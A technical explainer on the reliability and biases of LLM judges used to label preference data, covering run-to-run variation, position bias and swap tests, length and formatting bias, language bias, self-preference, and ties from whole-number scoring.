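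Agreement is higher on ordinary pairs. For *TaP*, a project that generates Chinese preference data, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had six models judge 300 randomly sampled pairs in both orders. Any two models agreed on about 90% to 96% of pairs, compared with 77% to 80% for any two of the three human annotators. The models also agreed with each other more than with the people, so their high agreement may partly reflect shared habits.

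### What repeated voting can do

A developer can run a judge several times and keep the majority verdict. Yagubyan estimated how often that verdict would match the majority of all 50 runs. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%.

If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three runs would be enough for a majority vote to match the judge's more common verdict 95% of the time. More runs are needed because the flips are concentrated on close pairs, where extra runs improve the vote slowly. The table shows the probability of a match, assuming that the judge never declares a tie and that runs are independent.

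| Judge's long-run split | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 80% | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 54–46 | 54% | 56% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% on one coding question and one mathematics question. At a true split of 54–46, a majority vote would need more than 400 runs to match the judge's more common verdict 95% of the time. Across the 15 questions with average flip rates of at least 10%, Yagubyan found that 15 runs were enough for a 90% match, but 50 weren't enough for 95%.

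All these percentages measure how well a vote recovers the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. Like voting among annotators, voting across runs doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for the first response if the order never changes. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini returned large majorities for opposite responses, at least one of them was wrong by any standard that allows a single winner. A judge can be very repeatable and still inaccurate. Norman and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but its kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench was 0.29.

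### One run hides a near tie

Suppose a judge compares a poem in couplets with a looser poem 50 times, and chooses the couplets in 27 runs and the looser poem in 23. A developer who runs the judge only once will record a nearly arbitrary winner, and the stored label will look the same as one from a pair that the judge would decide 50–0. All 50 runs would show that the judge barely distinguishes the poems, but not which one it favours, because the 95% confidence interval for the couplets' share is about 40% to 68%.

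Near ties were common in Yagubyan's data. In 11 of the 58 combinations of judge and question, the most common verdict came up in fewer than the 33 of 50 runs needed to differ significantly from an even split.

A few runs may not show that a judge is almost evenly split between two responses. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but calculates that five identical verdicts are still compatible with a judge that would choose the other response up to about 45% of the time.

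Some models let developers read the probabilities of "A" and "B", which can reveal a near tie without many runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely verdict or score with an average weighted by these probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. This works less well if the judge writes an explanation first, because the explanation usually settles the verdict before the judge gives it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on one benchmark, asking for an explanation cut the standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

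Temperature 0 makes near ties harder to see, because a judge that leans 55–45 will give the same verdict almost every time. If a judge favours the more detailed response by this margin on 1,000 similar pairs, sampling at temperature 1 would produce about 550 labels for the more detailed response and 450 for the other. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels would learn a reward gap of about 0.2. At temperature 0, nearly all 1,000 labels would favour the more detailed response, and the reward model would learn a strong preference for it.

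## Position bias in LLM judges

An LLM judge has position bias if it tends to favour a response because of where it appears, first or second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as "more detailed and organized". When the answer from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, came first, GPT-4 preferred that one, also for being more detailed. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so a developer who read only one wouldn't notice the bias.

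### The swap test

The usual check is to run the judge twice on the same pair, reversing the order the second time. Researchers summarise the results with two measures that are easy to confuse:

- The swap flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.
- The tilt is how far the first position's share of all verdicts, over both orders, departs from one half. A tie counts as half a verdict for each position.

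Suppose a judge that can't declare ties compares 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 20 of them, a flip rate of 20%. If it picked the response shown first both times on all 20, the first position won 120 of the 200 verdicts, a tilt of 10 percentage points from an even split. This is the largest tilt possible here, because the tilt can't exceed half the flip rate. If 10 of the pairs favored the first position and the other 10 favored the second, the tilt would be zero, but the order would still decide the label on all 20.

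Judges also change their verdicts between identical runs, so some flips would happen without swapping the responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated some comparisons without changing the order. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, but it preferred the same response in both orders only 76% of the time, a difference that randomness can't explain.

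Wang and colleagues measured how far a judge's verdict probabilities shift between the two orders, which neither of these measures shows. Asking for a verdict without an explanation always reduced the average squared difference, even when it increased the average absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so written explanations seem to cause more of the very large shifts.

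### A gap smaller than the bias

Position bias is a shift that reverses direction when the responses swap places. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to whichever response comes first, has no random error, and compares the two goldfish poems. The couplets are better by 0.3.

- With the couplets first, the perceived gap is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the couplets win.
- With the looser poem first, the perceived gap is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the couplets lose.

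If the verdict depends on which response comes first, a developer who runs the judge once, in random order, will get a reversed label half the time. Running the judge in both orders and requiring the verdicts to agree will produce a tie instead.

If the couplets were better by 0.6, they would win in both orders. So the order changes the verdict of a judge with no other error only when the gap is smaller than the bias. The flip rate therefore depends on both the pairs and the judge. The same judge would change its verdict on 40% of pairs in a dataset where 40% of gaps are below 0.5, but on only 5% where 5% are.

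Random error makes the boundary less sharp. With the logistic error of the Bradley-Terry model, the couplets would win 69% of the time when they come first and 45% of the time when they come second. If the order were random, 43.0% of labels would be wrong, compared with 42.6% without position bias. The bias adds few wrong labels here because random error alone already brings the judge close to guessing. It matters more for a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, such as one running at temperature 0.

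A developer who sees results from only one order can't separate the bias from the gap, because a win rate of 69% could come from a gap of 0.8 and no bias, or from a gap of 0.3 and a bias of 0.5. Results from both orders separate them. The log-odds of a win for the couplets are 0.8 in one order and −0.2 in the other, so the gap is their average, 0.3, and the bias is half their difference, 0.5.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *BayesJudge* and use it to estimate each judge's bias. Judges usually return verdicts instead of probabilities, so the method has to combine evidence from many pairs. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, it estimated a bias of 0.01 for a judge designed to be neutral and 1.40 for one designed to favour the first position. When the researchers gave it only one order of each pair, its estimates remained clearly wrong.

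### The first measurements

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested position bias on pairs of deliberately similar answers. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three LLM judges compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When their verdicts changed with the order, all three judges mostly favoured the first answer.

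Claude's preference was partly for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56%, and the verdicts that still changed when the answers were swapped favoured the second answer more often than the first. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. They also noted that even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

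In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared answers from different chatbots, again on 80 questions. The judge scored both answers in one prompt, and their order often affected its judgment even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it.

| Judge | Verdict changes, Vicuna against ChatGPT | Verdict changes, Vicuna against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
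| GPT-4 | 46% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 83% | 53% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT's own answers on 2 of 80 questions when its answer was listed first and on 66 when it was listed second. A developer who used ChatGPT as the judge and always listed Vicuna second would have labelled Vicuna's answer "chosen" for most of the questions.

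These judges are obsolete, but some later small models are no more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* reports swap tests on 1,120 pairs of answers. The two orders produced different verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Consistency and the quality gap

If position bias mainly affects close pairs, judges should become more consistent as the quality gap grows. GPT-4's results in the table fit this, because Alpaca was a much weaker chatbot than ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdicts often changed if the scores were at most 1 point apart, and were fairly stable if they were at least 3 points apart. But these scores came from GPT-4, the same judge being tested for bias.

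Shi and colleagues ran the largest study of this relationship, with 15 judges, about 40 answering models and over 150,000 judgments. They compared each model's answers with a fixed baseline on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Consistency rose with the quality gap for every judge on both benchmarks, although individual results varied widely around the trend.

Some of this trend is built into the way they measured the gap. For each model they calculated

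win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs,

and defined the quality gap as the distance between this win rate and one half. Suppose a judge is inconsistent on 80 of 100 pairs. Those pairs count as 40 wins, so the win rate must fall between 40% and 60%. The measured gap can't exceed 10 points, even if one model's answers are far better than the other's. A judge that often changes its verdict will therefore appear to be comparing close pairs.

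Testing independently whether a judge is more consistent when the quality gap is larger requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science (2025)* used human reviewers' scores of research papers. A model compared each pair of papers on 20 points, in both orders. It was more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the effect was weak. The researchers had deliberately chosen papers of clearly different quality, which left few close pairs and may have hidden a stronger relationship. The model was also answering narrower questions than which paper was better overall.

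So the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Developers also can't count on a judge to favor the same position on every task. Shi and colleagues scored each judge from −1, for always picking the first answer, to +1, for always picking the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 scored 0.02 and −0.13. A correction estimated on one kind of task could therefore make the labels worse on another.

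### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent judges in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs one chosen response with one rejected response. All judges ran at temperature 0. The researchers measured tilt and verbosity bias on MT-Bench for every judge, and found the verbosity bias to be very small. They also ran repeated swap tests on 17 judges.

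The reported tilt ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows six of the judges that also took the swap tests. A test-retest reliability of 1 means perfect repeatability.

| Judge | Reported tilt, MT-Bench | Swap flips, MT-Bench | Swap flips, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
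| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Across the 17 judges, the average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The two strongest judges in the table, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench. A judge with little overall preference for either position can still be inconsistent. MiniMax M2.7 had little such preference but changed its verdict about as often as Qwen, and its low reliability suggests that many of those changes were random.

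Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a reported tilt above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". The gap model predicts it for any judge with a large shift and little random error.

Nine of the 17 judges have tilts that are too large for their flip rates, since a judge's tilt can be at most half its flip rate. Qwen's tilt of 0.192, for example, would require a flip rate of at least 38%, but its flip rate on the same benchmark was 19%. The two measures come from separate runs, but at temperature 0 this is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

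Ties may be the cause, because the paper defines tilt as the distance between the first position's win rate and one half but doesn't explain how it counts ties. If ties count toward the total but not as wins, a judge that called 38% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly would get a tilt of 0.19 with no position bias at all. The flip rates are safer evidence, and they still support the main finding about Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also turned off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before answering.

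Soumik (2026), a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that position bias is now negligible. It measured a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 50 pairs of identical responses and letting the judge declare a tie. A judge can get a perfect score on this test just by noticing that the texts match. The 2023 judges always called identical answers a tie, yet they changed their verdicts on a third or more of the pairs that were merely similar. Soumik's result is therefore compatible with substantial bias on close pairs.

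### Raw agreement and kappa on different items

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%, but its kappa was only 0.511. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. The researchers attribute this difference to chance agreement.

Chance agreement is too small to explain the whole gap between a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. If all verdicts were equally common, that raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77 with three possible verdicts and 0.70 with two. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%.

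The two figures probably cover different items. Raw agreement excludes every comparison that people labeled a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement over all items. Including ties would then explain about half of the difference, by lowering agreement from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance would explain the other half.

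Older results on the same benchmark support this explanation. In 2023, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on 85% of MT-Bench's first answers when the researchers dropped ties and inconsistent verdicts, and on 66% when they counted both as ties. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.898. Correcting for chance alone would give 0.91.

An 85% agreement rate that excludes ties is weak evidence of how well a judge labels close pairs, where position bias has the most effect.

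### What the remedies do to close pairs

The 2023 experiments showed that asking the judge to ignore the order doesn't remove position bias. The other remedies change how developers present the pair or combine the verdicts. The table shows four of these applied to the goldfish poems, with a gap of 0.3 and a bias of 0.5. The last column adds the logistic random error, which is independent between runs.

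| Remedy | Runs | Without random error | With random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Reversed half the time | 43% reversed |
| Record a tie unless both orders agree | 2 | Always a tie | 31% correct, 17% reversed, 52% ties |
| Discard the pair unless both orders agree | 2 | Always discarded | 52% discarded, 35% of the rest reversed |
| Average the margins from both orders | 2 | Always correct | 40% reversed |

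Randomizing the order is the easiest remedy, but it still leaves some individual labels wrong, as it does with human annotators. If the judge also has random error, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on many such pairs would still estimate the gap at 0.28, close to the true 0.3. Without random error, the labels would split evenly and the estimated gap would be zero.

Recording a tie when the winner depends on the order is more cautious, and "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" uses this method in its experiments. The tie at least marks the pair as close. However, it doesn't mean that the responses are equally good, and training that treats it as a true tie will push a real gap of 0.3 towards zero.

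Soumik tested this rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. It raised agreement with human labels by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but produced no statistically significant gain for the other four judges. The gain for Flash was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Human ties counted as correct answers, so a rule that produces more ties could score better without getting better at choosing winners.

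Discarding inconsistent pairs has a less obvious effect. When both orders agree, the odds that they agree on the better response are

σ(g + b) σ(g − b) / [σ(−g − b) σ(−g + b)] = e^(2g),

where g is the gap and b is the bias. The bias cancels out completely, but the gap doubles. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would put the poems 0.6 apart instead of 0.3. Discarding also changes which pairs are left. It would remove 52% of pairs with a gap of 0.3 but only 10% of pairs with a gap of 3, so the dataset would have fewer close pairs.

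Averaging is the only one of the four remedies that recovers the right winner in the example without random error, because (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. It requires a score or probability from the judge, since one verdict for each response averages to a tie. It also assumes the bias is the same size in both orders.

Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging scores over both orders brings LLM judges closer to the majority judgment of three human annotators. When GPT-4 scored each pair six times in one randomly chosen order, it matched the annotators 60.9% of the time. When it scored each pair three times in each order, it matched them 62.5% of the time. ChatGPT improved from 55.6% to 58.7%. The comparisons are fair because both methods use six runs per pair, but on 80 questions the gains amount to only one to three more correct verdicts.

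They got a much larger improvement by sending the 20% of pairs with the most varied verdicts to people, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%. Much of that gain was guaranteed, because the human labels that replaced GPT-4's verdicts appear to be the same ones used to measure accuracy. If so, the figures imply that GPT-4 had been right on only about 7 of the 16 pairs sent to people, compared with 43 of the other 64, so variation in its verdicts was a useful sign of which labels were unreliable.

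## Length, style and self-preference bias in LLM judges

An LLM judge has verbosity bias if it favours the longer of two responses by more than the extra content deserves. For example, a judge should prefer a bean soup recipe that includes the soaking time to a shorter one that leaves it out, but it shouldn't favour a recipe for adding that people all over the world enjoy bean soup.

### Why swapping and repetition don't reveal it

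Swapping the order of two responses makes position bias favour the other one, but a bonus for length stays with the longer response. Suppose the couplets are the shorter of the two goldfish poems and better by 0.3. The table shows the gap in their favour that judges with no random error would measure.

| The judge adds | Couplets first | Couplets second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to the first response | 0.8 | −0.2 | Verdict depends on the order |
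| 0.5 to the longer response | −0.2 | −0.2 | Reversed label in both orders |
| 0.3 to the longer response | 0 | 0 | Apparent tie in both orders |

In the second row, the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders and on every run, so a developer who keeps only consistent verdicts would keep this one. If the judge also has random error, a majority vote over many runs makes the wrong verdict more likely, as with any consistent bias.

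In the last row the bias equals the gap, so the judge reports a tie or, if it has random error, splits its runs evenly. A gap of 2 and a length bonus of 2 would produce the same result, so a tie or an even split doesn't show that the two responses are close in quality.

Length bias also does more lasting damage than position bias, because a reward model can detect the length of every response and learn to favour longer ones. If developers shuffle the responses, their order is unrelated to the text, so the reward model can't learn to favour whichever came first.

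### Three ways to measure it

The easiest way to measure length bias is to correlate the difference in length with the judge's verdict on ordinary pairs of responses. This mixes bias with quality, since a fair judge will also favour longer responses if they tend to be better. It can also miss a bias if the longer responses tend to be worse.

Padding a response without adding content comes closer to an experiment. If the judge prefers the padded version, quality shouldn't be the reason. But padding meant to add nothing may still make an answer clearer or more tedious. A preference between two versions of the same answer also doesn't show how often length would decide a comparison between answers that differ in content.

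Regression estimates the effect of length while holding other measured features constant. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers of comparable quality when used as a judge in 2023 and 2024. Researchers responded by ranking models with a length-controlled win rate, which removes the length term from the fitted preferences. For example, if a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.5 log-odds to the model's longer answers, subtracting this leaves −0.09, or a win rate of 48%.

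The length correction brought rankings closer to those from human votes. But if longer answers contain more useful information and the regression does not include a measure of that information, the correction unfairly lowers their scores. According to another 2024 analysis, longer answers won mainly because they contained more information.

### Two conflicting results

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found correlations of 0.0004 to 0.0103 between length and verdict for their 21 judges. They concluded that, under standard pairwise instructions, validation no longer needs to treat verbosity bias as a main concern, but they warned that other instructions or tasks might give different results.

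In a study of ways to reduce judges' biases, Soumik used padding instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The markdown score is calculated the same way, but compares an answer that has headings and bullet points with the same content in plain prose. Norman and colleagues also tested all five of these judges.

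| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Padding score (Soumik) | Markdown score (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length matters most when the responses are otherwise equal, so some difference is expected, but probably not enough to explain correlations this small. A length bonus of 0.5 would produce a padding score of +0.24, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If quality gaps in a dataset had a standard deviation of 2 and were unrelated to length, the same bonus would make the longer response win about 57% of the time, and the correlation between being longer and winning would be about 0.15. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a win rate of only 50.5%.

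All 21 of the judges' correlations lie within 0.01 of each other. If some judges had a much stronger length bias than others, their correlations should differ more. The longer MT-Bench answers may be slightly worse, which would offset the bias, but the same offset can't cancel biases of different sizes.

The results might be so uniform because of how the study combined the two orders, though this is a conjecture. If the study recorded verdicts by position and didn't reverse the length difference when the responses swapped places, the two halves of the data would cancel out, and every judge would score close to zero whatever its bias.

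Each padding score is based on 50 pairs and could be off by roughly 0.25, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity may be chance. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, and Soumik counted the original as the longer version. One of the paper's summary claims is still that every judge prefers brevity, which contradicts its corrected figures.

As a control, Soumik paired 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. They evidently don't penalise useful length, although a judge that only counted words would also choose the full answers.

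Despite these weaknesses, the padding test is stronger evidence for a verbosity bias in Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than the correlations are against one. Newer judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared in the list. Longer answers may deserve some of that rise, especially since completeness was one of the five criteria, but we don't know how much, because the team's doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers.

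### Annotators who also like length

An LLM judge that favors long answers may only be reproducing human preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares experts with four LLM judges on the same pairs of answers to scientific questions. Its regression estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation, controlling for citations and the amount of unique content in each answer.

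In SciArena's 12,249 comparisons, the experts showed no reliable preference for longer or shorter answers (−1.2 percentage points), but Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 favoured longer ones. In ResearchQA, the experts favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, compared with 9.1 for Llama, 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four judges trained specifically to compare responses, showed no clear length preference in either dataset.

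If the standard is what these experts prefer, the three general-purpose judges give length too much weight in SciArena and perhaps too little in ResearchQA. But ResearchQA has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. If one model usually wrote longer answers and the experts preferred its answers for some other reason, that preference could appear in the regression as an effect of length.

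Annotators' preference for longer responses also makes human labels less useful for detecting a judge's length bias, because a judge with the same preference will agree with them. But not everyone shares this preference, and verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Formatting and references

Soumik's markdown scores are mostly larger than the padding scores. If there were no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 would mean it chose markdown on 88% of pairs. Position bias can't explain that score, because each pair appeared in both orders.

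The results by topic suggest that judges prefer Markdown partly because it can make an answer easier to read. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0 on creative writing, where headings and bullet points are of little use. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45.

Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs to find out whether people share the preference for markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, so they may have found the two versions about equally good. Two annotators, one of them the researcher, are too few to establish what readers in general want, but the gap between them and the judges near 97% is still large.

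Judges also react to references that they can't open. Hou and colleagues changed only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, either shuffling the words in the titles or altering the publication years. The judges' preference for that answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Penalising a garbled title is reasonable, but wrong past years lowered the preference more than impossible future ones, which is hard to explain if the judges were checking whether the references made sense.

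### What remedies change

Telling a judge to ignore length has little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias. The most successful on MT-Bench was to have the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, run it with the two responses in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human labels rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear improvement.

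The same strategy raised the padding scores of four of the five judges. Claude's went from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward extra text. These changes are uncertain with only 50 pairs, but agreement with people can't show that a remedy has reduced verbosity bias.

Results differed again on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better response with a superficially appealing one. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and reduced its markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49. The combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. A tie is never the correct answer on LLMBar, so every tie that a judge records when its verdicts conflict counts as an error.

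### Answers in different languages

Translation can change a response's language while keeping its content. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question, one in English and one in another of 14 languages, and told them to disregard language. A judge that is more accurate when the right answer is in English is favouring English.

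Most judges leaned towards English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus almost always leaned towards the language of the question.

LLM judges may favour text that is more predictable to them. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Language explained more of the remaining variation for Yoruba than for Chinese. However, another model had to rewrite the answers before researchers could measure their perplexity, which adds noise and may make the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

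### A judge's own answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Ansari and colleagues measured it by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure the bias, because a strong model should often win. The table shows three of the eight judges. The average ranks follow from the paper's win rates and overall rankings.

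| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen did so even though it ranked most rivals above itself. Claude's difference could hardly be larger, because it ranked its own answers close to first.

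The average of 1.22 places overstates how far a judge departs from a neutral ranking, because each of the other judges also promotes its own answer, which pushes the remaining seven down. Correcting for this reduces the average to about 1.07 places.

The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues added the models' names for 200 questions, the average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names doesn't remove it. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either.

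### When the judge's answer really is better

Strong models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was correct. The harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, occurred particularly on questions that the judge answered badly.

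Even when a judge prefers its own inferior answer, it may not be favouring that answer because it wrote it. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with one from another model. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer compared with the other model's.

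On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the re-examined results lost statistical significance after correction for how judges rate other models' inferior answers. Some bias remained, and among the Qwen 2.5 models it grew with size, to 9.2 points at 14 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion.

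This objection doesn't undermine Ansari's result, which compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, but a subtler version might. A model presumably writes the kind of answer that it favors as a judge, so it will tend to rank its own answer highly even if it has no bias towards its own text as such. Whether this is an error depends on whether doctors would judge answers by the same standards.

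Some judges favour other models' outputs over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. It also found no significant correlation between a model's quality and its self-preference, so choosing a stronger judge is not a reliable way to avoid the bias.

### Related models and familiar text

Judges can also favour text from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older open-weight families compare answers from smaller and larger models in those families, but no judge assessed its own answers. They ran each comparison in both orders and split the credit if the winner changed.

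The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more credit than the other three judges did. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the credit in their comparisons from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would suggest a strong bias in the Qwen judge (62.0% against 46.0%) and none in the Yi judge (49.7% against 50.1%), because the Qwen answers were strong and the Yi answers were weak.

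The average increase across the four families was 6.7 points. This is a bonus of about 0.3 in Bradley-Terry terms, enough to turn the couplets' advantage in the earlier example into an apparent tie. Controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from related models. On average, judges assigned tokens in those answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other models' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their regression, the estimated preference shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since related models may also favor similar content.

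The risk from self-preference bias depends on which models wrote the responses. If one model wrote both responses in a pair, as in the LLM-jp-4 data, a bonus for that model's text applies to both and cancels out. If the dataset mixes models and the judge is related to one of them, the bonus can reverse labels on close pairs. A bonus for length can reverse labels in either case.

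## Ties and cycles created by the scoring format

When a judge scores responses one at a time, the developer gets the label by comparing the scores. Most judges give whole-number scores, so rounding can decide the label. If a judge would score two poems 7.4 and 6.6 without rounding, it gives both a 7 and the pair becomes a tie. If it would score them 7.4 and 7.6, it gives them a 7 and an 8, so the scores of two nearly equal poems differ by a full point.

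If the unrounded scores of two responses are less than a point apart and can fall anywhere on the scale, the chance that they round to the same whole number is 1 minus the gap. A gap of 0.2 produces a tie 80% of the time and a one-point difference the other 20%, while a gap of 0.8 still produces a tie 20% of the time. Whether a tie occurs depends on where the scores fall relative to the rounding boundaries as well as on the gap, whereas in threshold models of ties only the perceived gap matters.

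Filtering by margin doesn't remove rounding error. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, kept helpfulness pairs whose scores were at least 2 apart. On a whole-number scale, two responses can score exactly 2 apart whether their unrounded scores would differ by 1.1 or by 2.9.

Rounding can create ties but can't reverse a label, because the response the judge considers better never gets the lower score. Reversals appear when a developer breaks the ties at random or by a rule such as picking the longer response.

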